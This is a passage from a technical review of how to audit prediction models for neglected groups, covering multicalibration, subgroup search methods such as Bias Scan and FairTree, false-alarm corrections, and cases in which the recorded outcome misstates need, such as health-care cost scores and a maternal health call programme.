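Mortgage applications were an exception among the tabular datasets, because multicalibration lowered the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for the better models. The neural network's worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the training data was used for multicalibration, but its accuracy was then about two percentage points lower than with 10%, the share that gave the highest accuracy.

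Multicalibration did better on images and text, where the datasets were larger. It reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that classifies images of tissue. For a model that detects toxic comments, the original multicalibration algorithm reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. Multicalibration did better than isotonic regression for a model that classifies product reviews, reducing the error from 0.094 to 0.047 rather than 0.078, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%.

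### Why the later results look better

Tax and colleagues write that their results contradict two of these findings: that isotonic regression is often competitive with multicalibration, and that operators may have to give up some accuracy to achieve multicalibration. But the two teams' results largely agree on the small datasets that both used. MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression model by only 2.8% on MEPS and 4% on a set of 30,000 credit records. Its largest reduction, 93%, came on census data with 3.2 million records.

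The two teams also checked different groups. On Tax and colleagues' large collection of generated groups, MCGrad reduced the error by 56%, while isotonic regression reduced it by only 9.6%. Hansen and colleagues checked only their short lists, so they could not have seen most of this difference. The larger collection is the more relevant test for finding groups that nobody thought to monitor.

Part of MCGrad's advantage in the public tests may come from starting with logistic regression, a simple model. MCGrad lowered that model's log loss by about 10% on average, which suggests that the added trees learned patterns it had missed. A stronger model trained on the same data might have needed less correction. But the models on Looper were already boosted trees, and MCGrad still improved most of them.

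Isotonic regression is still competitive in some cases. Guy and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MCGrad, found that it gave the lowest multicalibration error on one census task, 0.032 compared with 0.042 for correction with boosted trees and 0.047 for no correction. It has no settings to tune and takes very little computing time, so an operator can easily try it first.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, revisit whether the correction is worth the training data it uses. They attribute part of the older algorithms' trouble to sorting scores into bands in every round, because a badly chosen band width can do more damage each time. They prove that MCGrad's style of boosting, which passes the exact score to the next round, can work with a single rounding step at the end if the trees are flexible enough to pick out the relevant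 groups and scores. This approach does not necessarily need less data, because more flexible trees are harder to learn.

Their guarantee also covers the worst group, whereas earlier guarantees for this approach held on average over groups. The difference matters for neglect because an average error of 0.01 across 100 groups is compatible with an error of 0.5 in one group and 0.005 in each of the others. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) gives the first proof of how quickly the repeated rounds converge. With these two results, MCGrad's approach is better understood than when Meta deployed it, but neither gives the size of the worst group's error in any of Meta's models.

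The correction seems most valuable when an operator applies a score developed elsewhere to a new population, as in the Israeli study, has a poorly calibrated model, or has enough data to check many combinations of attributes. An operator with a well-trained model, a few thousand records and a short list of groups should check the groups' calibration before setting data aside to correct it. SAHELI's estimates came from only 20 clusters of women, so a correction might have helped there, but nobody has tested this.

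### From better scores to more service

A COVID-19 risk score comes closest to showing how multicalibration works when a real service is being allocated. In March 2020, Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation, needed to know which members were most at risk but had no individual records of COVID-19 patients. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (Barda, Riesel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team trained a model on other severe respiratory infections and sepsis, then used multicalibration to match its predictions to published COVID-19 death rates for groups defined by age and sex.

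Care providers phoned members with a predicted risk of death of at least 10%, who made up about 4.3% of members older than ten. These members and the 6.7% with the next-highest risk got a text message. Clalit used the score, along with symptoms and exposure, to decide whom to test first. Doctors used it to decide which patients to reconsider for hospital admission and which to follow more closely at home.

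The score worked well overall. At a 5% threshold, it marked 15% of 4,179 confirmed patients as high-risk, including 88% of the 143 who died. The American public health agency's criteria identified 98% of those who died but marked 40% of patients as high-risk. The correction substantially raised older people's predicted risk while the thresholds stayed fixed, so it almost certainly changed who got a phone call. But the published results are not broken down by group, and 143 deaths are too few to compare many groups. The results also do not show how the correction changed the number of calls each group received.

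Tseng and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of methods for reducing bias in medical AI and found none that fully validated its method in real clinical use while monitoring fairness over time. Meta's live experiments tested models in use but gave no results by group. To learn whether multicalibration reduces neglect, researchers would have to count the people in need in each group, and how many of them get the service with and without the correction.

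## Searching the data for the worst-served group

Multicalibration corrects a model's scores without identifying the people whose scores were wrong. Supporters of automated search would have a program search the records for the group that the system treats worst, then give a description of that group to people who can judge what it means. A health worker who reads "works evenings and shares a phone" may know at once why those women miss their calls. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) argue in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* that this search should be kept separate from any repair. In their view, tools that find a problem and correct the model in one step encourage people to focus on fixing the model, when the remedy may be a change of policy.

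An invented dataset makes the methods easier to compare. A health line has 10,000 subscribers and records four things about each: work (none, daytime or evening), phone (own, shared or borrowed), age (under 25 or older) and place (rural or urban). Its model gives every subscriber a 30% chance of dropping out. That is right for everyone except 200 women who work evenings and have no phone of their own (120 share one and 80 borrow one). Half of them drop out. The overall dropout rate is 30.4%, so the forecast looks accurate for subscribers as a whole.

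### Bias Scan

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2017) introduced Bias Scan, which looks for the group whose outcomes give the strongest evidence against the model's forecasts. A group can include any selection of values for each attribute, such as "works evenings, shares or borrows a phone, any age, any place". The health line's four attributes allow 441 such groups, and four attributes with five values each would allow almost a million.

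The score compares two explanations of the data. Either the forecasts are right for everyone, or the odds of the outcome within the group are *q* times the forecast odds. With *p* as a person's forecast,

score = max over *q* of { log *q* × (number of members with the outcome) − sum over members of log(1 − *p* + *q*·*p*) }

For the 200 women, the best *q* is 2.3 and the score is 17.4, so the data are about 37 million times as likely under the second explanation as under the first. The full set of 1,000 evening workers, 34% of whom drop out, scores only 3.7. A group of 50 women with a 60% dropout rate would score 9.6, less than the 200 women, although its members fare worse. The scan therefore returns the group with the strongest evidence of error, which may not be the group with the largest error.

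To avoid scoring every group, the scan works on one attribute at a time. For a fixed *q*, each value of the attribute adds its own amount to the score, so the best group contains exactly the values whose amounts are positive. As *q* rises, a value's amount becomes positive at one point and stops being positive at another. These points divide the possible values of *q* into intervals, and the best selection stays the same within each interval. In an example from Boxer's team, an attribute with four values has at most eight such points and seven intervals, so the scan scores at most seven selections instead of 15. With 20 values, it scores at most 39 instead of more than a million.

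The scan then keeps that selection, moves to another attribute, and continues until no change to a single attribute raises the score. The group it finds may not be the highest-scoring one, so the scan repeats from many random starting selections.

A scan returns a highest-scoring group even if the model is perfect. To check whether chance could explain the score, Zhang and Neill simulate new outcomes for everyone, assuming the forecasts are right, then run the entire search on the simulated data and record the highest score. They repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated searches whose highest score is at least as high as the real one. Each simulated search has as many possible groups as the real search, so the test accounts for the number of groups.

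*Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, 2023) derives a cautious threshold for large datasets that requires no simulation. If people's attributes occur in *M* distinct combinations, a score above 0.202·*M* + 0.86·√*M* will occur by chance at most 5% of the time. The health line has 36 combinations, which gives a threshold of 12.4, so the score of 17.4 is significant. With 1,000 combinations, the threshold would be 229. Recording more about people lets a scan describe more groups, but each group then needs a much higher score to be significant.

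Zhang and Neill tried the scan on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among 6,172 defendants, the forecasts were too low for those with more than five earlier offences (60% predicted, 72% observed) and too high for those with none (38% predicted, 29% observed). After they added earlier offences to the model, the scan found two more groups. For 1,101 men under 25, the forecast was 50% and the observed rate 60%. For 202 women arrested for minor offences, the forecast was 38% and the observed rate 21%, but this group included only women with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. There is no obvious reason to include a score of 3 but not 4, so part of this description is probably noise. The list of scores remained even after the scan's optional penalty on long lists of values had removed race and earlier offences from the description.

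Such errors matter when places are limited. In a set of credit records, the scan found 825 borrowers whose risk a model overestimated (90% predicted, 79% observed). They filled 470 of the 496 places in the 1% ranked riskiest. Correcting their predicted odds reduced that number to 286.

### Comparing a group with its counterparts

Bias Scan compares a group's outcomes with its forecasts. Conditional Bias Scan, which Boxer and colleagues propose, tests whether members of a protected class fare worse than similar people outside it. The auditor names the class, and a model estimates the outcome each member would have if membership made no difference. The model learns from non-members, giving more weight to those who resemble members. The scan then compares members' actual outcomes with these estimates to find the most disadvantaged subgroup, and a permutation test accounts for the size of the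 search.

Boxer's team counted COMPAS scores of 5 or more as high risk because the instructions for COMPAS advise supervision agencies to consider defendants with those scores carefully. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 42% of Black defendants and 20% of others had high-risk scores. The scan found a wider gap among men, 44% compared with 19%. It also found that older men with up to five earlier offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores, although the scores were well calibrated for older and younger defendants as a whole.

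The choice of measure affects which groups the scan reports. Boxer's team simulated accurate forecasts for a group whose true rate of the outcome was higher. Scans that compared error rates reported this group, while a scan that compared outcomes among people with the same forecast did not. An auditor who uses error rates will therefore sometimes find groups whose needs differ but whose forecasts are correct, and whether that counts as neglect depends on the service.

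### Solving the search exactly

Bias Scan may miss the highest-scoring group. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, define a measure for which a program can find the best group and prove that no other group beats it:

discrepancy = max over groups *S* of | *S*'s share of population 1 − *S*'s share of population 2 |

An auditor of a health line could take the women in need whom it reached as one population and those it missed as the other. Each group is defined by a rule, which is a list of conditions joined by "and". The search for the best rule is an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each possible condition, recording whether the rule includes it, and a variable for each person, recording whether they satisfy the rule. Linear constraints connect the two sets of variables. A standard solver can rule out large sets of rules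 at once by showing that none could beat the best rule found so far.

The researchers tested this on American census data with up to 14 attributes and more than five billion possible groups. The solver finished within ten minutes in almost every run, and the 13 exceptions combined many attributes with many people. HumanCompatible's *Bias Detection*, the guide to a free toolbox, shows how to print the result as a short rule, such as a race combined with an age range. The toolbox can also check a single group the auditor chooses, according to *humancompatible.detect* (2025). *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses the same kind of search while training a model.

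The group with the largest measured discrepancy may rank first only by chance. Němeček and colleagues prove that the data needed to limit this error grow only in proportion to the number of attributes, although the number of groups grows exponentially. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, however, their formula still requires about 142,000 people in each population to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by no more than five points. Their experiments suggest that much smaller samples are often enough.

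The measure itself is a bigger obstacle to finding neglected minorities, because a small group cannot produce a large difference in shares. The 200 women in the invented dataset make up 3.3% of those who drop out and 1.4% of those who stay, a difference of 1.9 points. For a group containing half of all subscribers, the two shares would typically differ by about 1.1 points through chance alone. Among dozens of large groups, one could easily show a larger difference than the 200 women.

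### Pattern mining and slice finding

Another approach is to list every group above a minimum size and sort the list. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis built DivExplorer on algorithms for finding items that shoppers often buy together, and extended it in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021). They measure a group's divergence, its rate of some result minus the overall rate. In the invented dataset, evening workers who share a phone have a divergence of 19.6 points.

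The minimum size makes the search fast, because adding a condition can never make a group larger. If the minimum is 100 women and only 80 work evenings and borrow a phone, the program skips that group and every smaller group within it, such as the rural women or the young women. Error rates do not allow this shortcut, because a smaller group's rate can be much higher or lower than that of the group containing it. Pastor and colleagues criticise an earlier method, Slice Finder, because it stops subdividing a group once it finds a large and statistically significant error there, and so may miss a worse group inside. Their program can evaluate 100,000 groups in about a dozen seconds.

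The list can be long and repetitive. In one analysis of the COMPAS data, men under 25 with more than three earlier offences had a false-positive rate of 68%, compared with 9% overall. The next entry was the same group with women included, and its rate was almost as high. To show which conditions matter, the team divides a group's divergence among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory. This method adds the conditions in every possible order and averages the change in divergence as each is added. Youth and earlier offences contributed about equally, and being male contributed little, so an auditor could reasonably drop "men" from the description.

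The same method works on rankings. If an auditor scores each selected person 1 and everyone else 0, a group's divergence is the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. This suits a service with a fixed number of calls, but it measures only service received, not need.

SliceLine, a later relative of Slice Finder, speeds up the search with matrix arithmetic. It needs attributes in categories, so an auditor has to divide ages into bands first. If the bands are 18 to 30 and 31 to 45, a problem among women aged 27 to 34 will show up weakly in both. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids the bands by adapting a method that psychologists use to find unfair test questions. It puts people in order of age and keeps a running total of each person's error minus the average error. If age makes no difference, the total stays near zero. If the total moves too far from zero, this indicates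 that the error changes with age, and the program splits people at the age where the total was furthest from zero. A single test covers all possible cut-off ages. The program then repeats the process within each group.

FairTree also distinguishes errors that tend to go in one direction from errors that are just larger. An automated essay marker might consistently mark non-native speakers too low, or it might mark some of them accurately and others almost at random. Both would be unfair, but raising all their marks by the same amount would help only in the first case.

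Methods that divide people one attribute at a time can fail on the earlier example of old and young, rural and urban users. Dividing people by age alone or place alone shows no difference, so the program may do neither. In *Locating disparities in machine learning*, von Zahn, Hinz and Feuerriegel (2023) grow 25 trees, each from a random sample of people, and allow each division to use only a few randomly chosen attributes. Some trees then happen to divide people by age or place first, and the gap appears when they next divide by the other.

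### Clustering where errors vary

Hierarchical bias-aware clustering looks for people who resemble each other and share a problem, and it needs no demographic data. A typical version goes like this:

1. Put everyone in one cluster and record an error or other result for each person.
2. Pick the cluster in which that result varies most.
3. Divide it in two by putting people with similar features together, without using the result.
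4. Keep the division if both parts are large enough and one does clearly worse than the cluster it came from.
5. Repeat until no cluster is worth dividing.

High variation within a cluster suggests that it mixes well-served and badly served people, though it may also come from noisy data. The features used for clustering can be anything the service already records, such as listening times or the type of phone. Auditors can then check whether the worst-served cluster corresponds to a social group, as Holstege and colleagues did with Dutch student grants.

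Clustering produces a profile of each group, not a rule for membership. A report might describe a cluster as "younger than average, mostly evening workers, often without their own phone", and a woman who reads it could not be sure whether she belongs. Clustering also dilutes a problem that depends on one or two conditions, because every feature affects the grouping. If a cluster of 900 women contained 150 of the 200 neglected ones, its dropout rate would be 33%, and it would be hard to tell that some of its members drop out at a rate of 50%.

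The table shows what each method would be likely to return for the invented health line.

| Method | Likely result | How readable it is | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Scan | All 200 women | One rule, sometimes with odd lists of values | "Old and urban, or young and rural" as one group |
| Maximum subgroup discrepancy | The 200 women, or a large group that differs by chance | One short rule | The same "or" between combinations; small groups seldom win |
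| Pattern mining, minimum size 100 | The 120 who share a phone, but not the 80 who borrow one | Short rules in a long, repetitive list | Any group below the minimum size |
| Bias-aware clustering | A larger cluster that includes many of the 200 | An average profile | A group set apart by one or two exact conditions |

### False alarms

With 20 yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can define 40 groups using one condition, 760 using two and 9,120 using three, for a total of 9,920. If the service treats everyone alike and the auditor tests each group at the 5% level, about 496 groups will look unusually badly or unusually well served by chance.

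Under the Bonferroni correction described earlier, a group is flagged only if its result would occur by chance about once in 200,000 tries or less often. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm to at most 5%, but it also raises the number of dropouts needed to show that a forecast is wrong. For a group of 200 women with a forecast dropout rate of 30%, or 60 dropouts, that number rises from 73 in a single planned test to about 90 after the correction.

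Sample splitting means finding a group in one part of the data and testing it on another. Splitting alone does not remove all false alarms. If the auditor finds 496 suspicious groups in one half of the data and tests them at the 5% level in the other half, about 25 will pass by chance even if none is really neglected. But the auditor has to correct for only those 496 tests, or for ten if only the ten most suspicious groups are tested.

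Splitting the data leaves only about 100 of the 200 women in each half. The table gives the approximate chance of detecting the group. In the last column, the group must first make the list of ten and then pass a corrected test. That calculation treats the 9,920 groups as unrelated.

| True dropout rate (forecast 30%) | One planned test | Bonferroni, all data | Split in half, ten best tested |
|---|---|---|---|
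| 40% | 85% | 8% | 6% |
| 45% | 99% | 52% | 38% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 93% | 81% |

A search can therefore find a group of 200 only if the service treats it very differently from everyone else. If an auditor had thought of the group beforehand, a ten-point gap would probably have been enough to detect it. For a fixed list of groups, the Bonferroni correction detects more than splitting the data does. Splitting is more useful when nobody can list the possible groups in advance, as with clusters, or when the auditor wants to know how large the gap is. A search picks groups partly by chance, so the data used to find a group usually overstates its gap. In several datasets, Zhang and Neill found that groups identified in one half of the data had smaller errors in the same direction in the other half.

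Some corrections are less severe than the Bonferroni correction, which ignores the overlap between groups. Bias Scan accounts for this overlap through simulated searches. von Zahn and colleagues test their groups on the unused half of the data and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported groups. Slice Finder gives the search an error budget that each test reduces and each discovery partly restores. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats slice-finding methods as sources of candidates, to be believed only after validation separate from any search that used the outcomes.

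The correction can change which findings remain significant. Pastor's team reports a t-value for each group, which is the group's divergence divided by the uncertainty of the estimate. In a search through 9,920 groups, a finding needs a t-value of about 4.6 to pass. Young men with more than three earlier offences would pass with a value of 6.1, but young Black men held for between a week and three months, who are also on the list, would fail with a value of 3.8.

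An auditor who repeats the search every week adds further chances of a false alarm, which calls for tests designed for continuous checking.

### Where a model errs, and for whom

A gap between two groups can have two causes. Suppose a model underestimates need by 20 points for everyone who works evenings and is accurate for everyone else. If 80% of rural women and 20% of urban women work evenings, it underestimates need by an average of 16 points for rural women and four for urban women. The gap is 12 points, although the model makes the same error for rural and urban women who work the same hours. The gap would also be 12 points if the model underestimated need by 12 points for every rural woman and was accurate for every urban woman. In the first case the operator should look at evening work, and in the second at what the model gets wrong about rural women.

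The local audit that Modenesi and colleagues propose separates these cases. It divides people into "pockets" whose members are similar in the features that predict the outcome. Within each pocket it then estimates two quantities:

where: μ = average of (forecast − outcome) in the pocket

for whom: δ = that average for one group − the same average for another group in the pocket

The program forms the pockets by training a random forest of 200 decision trees to predict the outcome. Two people count as similar if many trees put them in the same end point. Features that do not help predict the outcome have little influence, so the pockets reflect what matters for need or risk. The program links each person to the roughly 30 most similar people, keeps the mutual links, and identifies communities in the resulting network. A simpler second set of pockets catches errors that follow one strong predictor.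 The program fixes the rules for assigning people to pockets before using a separate audit sample to estimate all the errors, with confidence intervals that hold jointly.

Modenesi's team applied this to synthetic records based on the American care-management algorithm that predicted costs. They converted its score into a forecast of how many chronic conditions a patient had. Overall the forecast was almost exact, at 1.35 conditions per patient compared with 1.36 observed. But it was too low by 0.78 in a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which contained a third of the records, and too high in the four healthier pockets. Both causes of a racial gap were present. About 49% of Black patients' records were in the high-blood-pressure pocket, compared with 33% of white patients' records, and within that pocket the forecast underestimated Black patients' conditions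 by 0.61 more than white patients'.

The second application was to APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. It predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, and 8.1% did. Much of this error came from a low-risk group containing half of the patients, where it predicted that 5.4% would die and 2.4% did. The audit detected no error in a moderate-risk group.

Unlike most searches, the audit also reports where it cannot reach a conclusion. To test a pocket, it needs at least 100 people from each group in the audit sample, and further conditions apply to rare outcomes. In the intensive care data, only two pockets had enough data to compare Black and white patients. The audit sample is 30% of the records, so it would contain about 60 of the health line's 200 neglected women. If these women formed their own pocket, the audit would list it as untested. That is less misleading than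 reporting no problem, but it would not help them unless somebody collected more data.

### Tests with planted groups

Nobody knows all the neglected groups in a real service, so researchers test a method by planting an error in a known group and checking whether the method finds it. Zhang and Neill distorted the odds for 100 records and compared Bias Scan with lasso, a regression method that looks for combinations of attributes associated with errors. When they put the whole error in one combination, lasso detected it more often. When they spread the error over several related combinations, Bias Scan detected it about 60% of the time and lasso about 25%. With eight related combinations, Bias Scan found 75% of the affected records on average, and 80% of the records it returned were affected. The figures for lasso were 35% and 45%.

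Boxer's team planted errors in 100 versions of the COMPAS data. All four variants of Conditional Bias Scan identified the affected group more accurately than either the search by Kearns and colleagues or a related method that corrects average errors. Those two methods did about as well only when the error affected the entire protected class.

Groups defined by a continuous attribute, such as age, were harder to find. Von Zahn's team ran tests in which people within a certain age range had different outcomes from everyone else. A single tree found the right range in less than 15% of runs. An adapted version of Bias Scan, which treated each year of age as a separate category, matched the team's own method only when the disparity reached about 30 points.

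Modenesi's team planted errors that affected everyone in some region of the data. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with a penalty for both missed people and people flagged wrongly. With the smaller of two error sizes, the local audit beat every available alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. These are four of them:

| Where the error was | Local audit | Grouping by the model's own errors | Best other method |
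|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary region, simple risk pattern | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Two regions with opposite errors | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Region unrelated to the outcome, continuous outcome | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Region unrelated to the outcome, rare yes-or-no outcome | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With the error doubled, the audit won in only eight scenarios and lost to at least one alternative in six. This weakness comes from its design. For example, if a software fault stopped calls to phones on one network, and the choice of network had nothing to do with need, the affected women would be scattered across all the pockets. A search that uses the errors themselves would do better in that case. When nothing was wrong, the audit's false alarm rate was about 3% to 5% in most tests, but 9% when people came from 150 units, such as hospitals, whose members had related outcomes.

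Experiments by Ravishankar and colleagues show that a good search can return an unexpected group when a model's errors affect different people from those whose training data were distorted. The researchers distorted training data so that women, or only white women, appeared more likely to reoffend than they were, then trained models on these data and ran Bias Scan on the models' forecasts. They measured overlap as the number of people in both the group whose data they had distorted and the group the scan returned, divided by the number in either. For women as a whole, overlap was close to 1 when the distortion was large. For white women, it was about 0.9 with a random forest but never rose much above 0.4 with logistic regression. The logistic regression model could not represent an effect specific to white women, so it learned smaller errors about all women and all white people instead. When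 the researchers added a term for white women, the overlap rose to nearly 1.

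## Does the recorded outcome measure need? Evidence from health care

Most of the methods described so far trust the recorded outcome. Multicalibration moves forecasts towards it, and a scan looks for people whose forecasts miss it. Service floors are an exception because they use no outcome at all. The objection to the other methods is that a model can predict the wrong thing accurately for every group and pass every check. For the average in any group,

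forecast − need = (forecast − recorded outcome) + (recorded outcome − need)

and these methods examine only the first bracket. Suppose 40% of the women in a village need a visit from a nurse, but only 20% ever ask for one. A model that forecasts requests gives them a 20% chance. Its error against the record is zero, but it understates need by 20 points. More data or a finer search for groups would not help, because the whole error lies in the second bracket. Only a separate measure of need can reveal it.

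### A score that predicted costs

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use commercial scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these systems, using a hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and past costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider any of their patients who scored above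 the 55th percentile.

The researchers had medical records as well as claims, so they could audit the score against both cost and illness.

| Patients with similar scores | White | Black | An auditor's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 | Almost no gap |
| Cost, top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 | Almost no gap |
| Active chronic conditions, at the programme's cut-off | 3.8 | 4.8 | Black patients are sicker |

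An auditor who compared only costs would find the score well calibrated for Black and white patients, even though Black patients at the cut-off had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Test results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

Both audits are correct. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer's team suggests that other barriers may explain the gap, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap in spending, an accurate forecast of cost will understate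 how sick Black patients are.

Recalibrating the score against costs in every group would therefore have left the problem in place. The Israeli researchers used the same method, but they recalibrated their clinical scores against recorded illness. Modenesi and colleagues' local audit found a racial gap in synthetic records based on this system, but only because they had first turned the score into a forecast of chronic conditions.

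### Replacing cost with illness

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the programme's cut-off. To measure the disparity, Obermeyer's team ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so the figure does not show the result of using a better measure of need, although people often quote it that way.

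The team also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. These give a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
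| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The group selected by illness accounted for less of the total cost but almost as much of the avoidable cost, which is the part that care management can reduce. So the hospital would have given up little by choosing the measure closer to need.

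Doctors corrected only a small part of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Enrolling patients with similar scores at random would have made that share 18.3%, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. A doctor's review of a list does little to help patients whom the score has ranked too low.

After the study, the score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting an outcome that combined health with cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to build a better measure into a later version. The reduction was measured on past data, and the study ended before any rollout, so it does not show that any hospital enrolled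 different patients as a result.

### Underpaid groups in health insurance

Costs also determine how much American insurers receive for each member. The Affordable Care Act, passed in 2010, bars insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of their health. Regulators compensate insurers with sicker members through risk adjustment, which uses a formula to predict each member's spending, mainly from age, sex and diagnoses.

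If the formula predicts too little spending for a group, insurers have a reason to neglect that group. Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, give the example of people with mental illness or addiction who cost $10,000 a year on average while the formula predicts $8,000. An insurer cannot turn these people away, but it can include fewer psychiatrists in its network or make their drugs more expensive so that these patients choose another plan. Zink and Rose cite evidence that insurers design benefits this way.

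Regulators usually check for underpayment one condition at a time. Zink and Rose (2021), in *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined By Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment*, automated the search for combinations:

1. Estimate a version of the payment formula and calculate, for each person, actual spending minus predicted spending.
2. Train 1,000 decision trees to predict this difference from age, sex and 12 chronic conditions. Each end point of a tree is a group, such as people with asthma and heart disease but no cancer.
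3. Repeat this for three years, with a million people sampled per year.
4. Keep only the groups that appear in at least 1% of the trees in every year.

They chose conditions that need specialists or long-term drugs because an insurer can discourage patients with those conditions through the doctors and drugs it covers. An auditor of another service could likewise choose attributes based on how the operator might fail people.

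The formula used in the individual insurance Marketplaces underpaid for most single conditions by an average of about $1,500 to $5,000 a year. For the most underpaid groups with several conditions, the shortfall was $10,000 to $29,600. Payments for people with asthma, heart disease and a mental health or substance use disorder fell short by up to $12,000, more than the sum of the shortfalls for each condition alone. Overpaid groups, mostly people with no chronic conditions, had overpayments of less than $1,000 each.

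The same search found no consistently underpaid group in Medicare, the programme for older Americans. The most underpaid groups changed from year to year. People with chronic viral infections, for instance, had an average underpayment of $358 in 2016 but overpayments in the next two years. An auditor with only the 2016 data might have reported them as a neglected group. Requiring a group to reappear in later years guards against this, much as sample splitting does.

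Once somebody has named a group, the formula is fairly easy to correct for it. In a 2020 study, Zink and Rose required average predicted spending for people with mental health and substance use disorders to match their average actual spending. This reduced the underpayment from $1,872 to $46 per person, while the share of spending differences that the formula explained fell only from 12.9% to 12.4%. Correcting the formula for several groups is harder. German and Dutch researchers added combinations of attributes found by a decision tree to their payment formulas. The results were mixed, and payments for other groups sometimes got worse.

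Actual spending is the right measure of an insurer's incentive, because the insurer has to pay those bills, but it is a poor measure of need if a group has been getting too little care. Irvin, Kondrich and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators*, added data on local poverty, education and insurance coverage to a model for privately insured adults. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the model's underestimate of spending for people in several kinds of disadvantaged area shrank by about $200 a year. In Medicare, however, researchers at Harvard and Yale found that spending on disadvantaged groups was similar to or well below spending on others, according to RevCycleIntelligence's *Should Population-Based Payments Account for Social Risk Factors?* Adding social data to a Medicare payment formula could reproduce this pattern and pay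 insurers less for the people who already get too little care.

### SAHELI and listening as the outcome

In SAHELI, the recorded outcome was engagement. The planner received one point for each week in which a woman listened to a message for more than 30 seconds, whether she had a good clinic nearby or no other source of advice.

By this measure, the calls worked. The first trial found 32% fewer lapses in engagement. Its budget allowed about 225 calls a week in each of the two groups that received them. According to *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the calls reached only 20% of each group in seven weeks, and the health workers did not know which group a woman belonged to.

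A later trial, which Verma and colleagues also report, compared two ways of training the model. It split 9,000 women into three equal groups. One got no calls, and the other two each got 300 calls a week for six weeks. The older method, which trains the model to forecast listening accurately, prevented 10% of the lapses seen without calls. The newer method, decision-focused learning, prevented 31%. It trains the model to produce the call list that yields the most listening, even if individual forecasts become less accurate. Auditing such a model's forecast errors reveals less about the quality of its decisions, and the choice of outcome matters more.

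The team's fairness checks used education and income. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) explains that health and field experts helped choose these as markers of disadvantage. It is reassuring that poorer and less educated women received extra calls, but this does not show that the women with the greatest need got calls.

ARMMAN has a rough measure of need. *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024) describes a risk score that gives a woman one point each for having no more than nine years of schooling, having a household income of 10,000 rupees or less, and not owning her phone. Breaking down results by this score would show whether women with several disadvantages benefit as much as others.

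ARMMAN could also change the planner's objective to reduce the starvation that index policies tend to produce. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) describes software that learns new rewards to replace the standard ones. In an analysis of 2,127 women with 71 calls per round, the new rewards spread calls much more evenly and left only seven women with no chance of a call.

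### Did more listening change behaviour?

In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) asked mothers 23 questions about health and the programme to test whether more listening had improved their knowledge and behaviour. Average listening had risen by 3.6% among women who received a call and fallen by 8.5% in the comparison group.

The paper presents the calcium and iron results described earlier as statistically significant, along with an improvement in knowing the baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). The iron result does not meet the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.098). The paper gives p-values for 22 questions, so we would expect about two below 0.10 by chance alone. None of the three results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction (p < 0.0023). The called group also did slightly worse on whether to feed a baby at night, and the evidence for that difference is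 about as strong (p = 0.103) as for the iron result.

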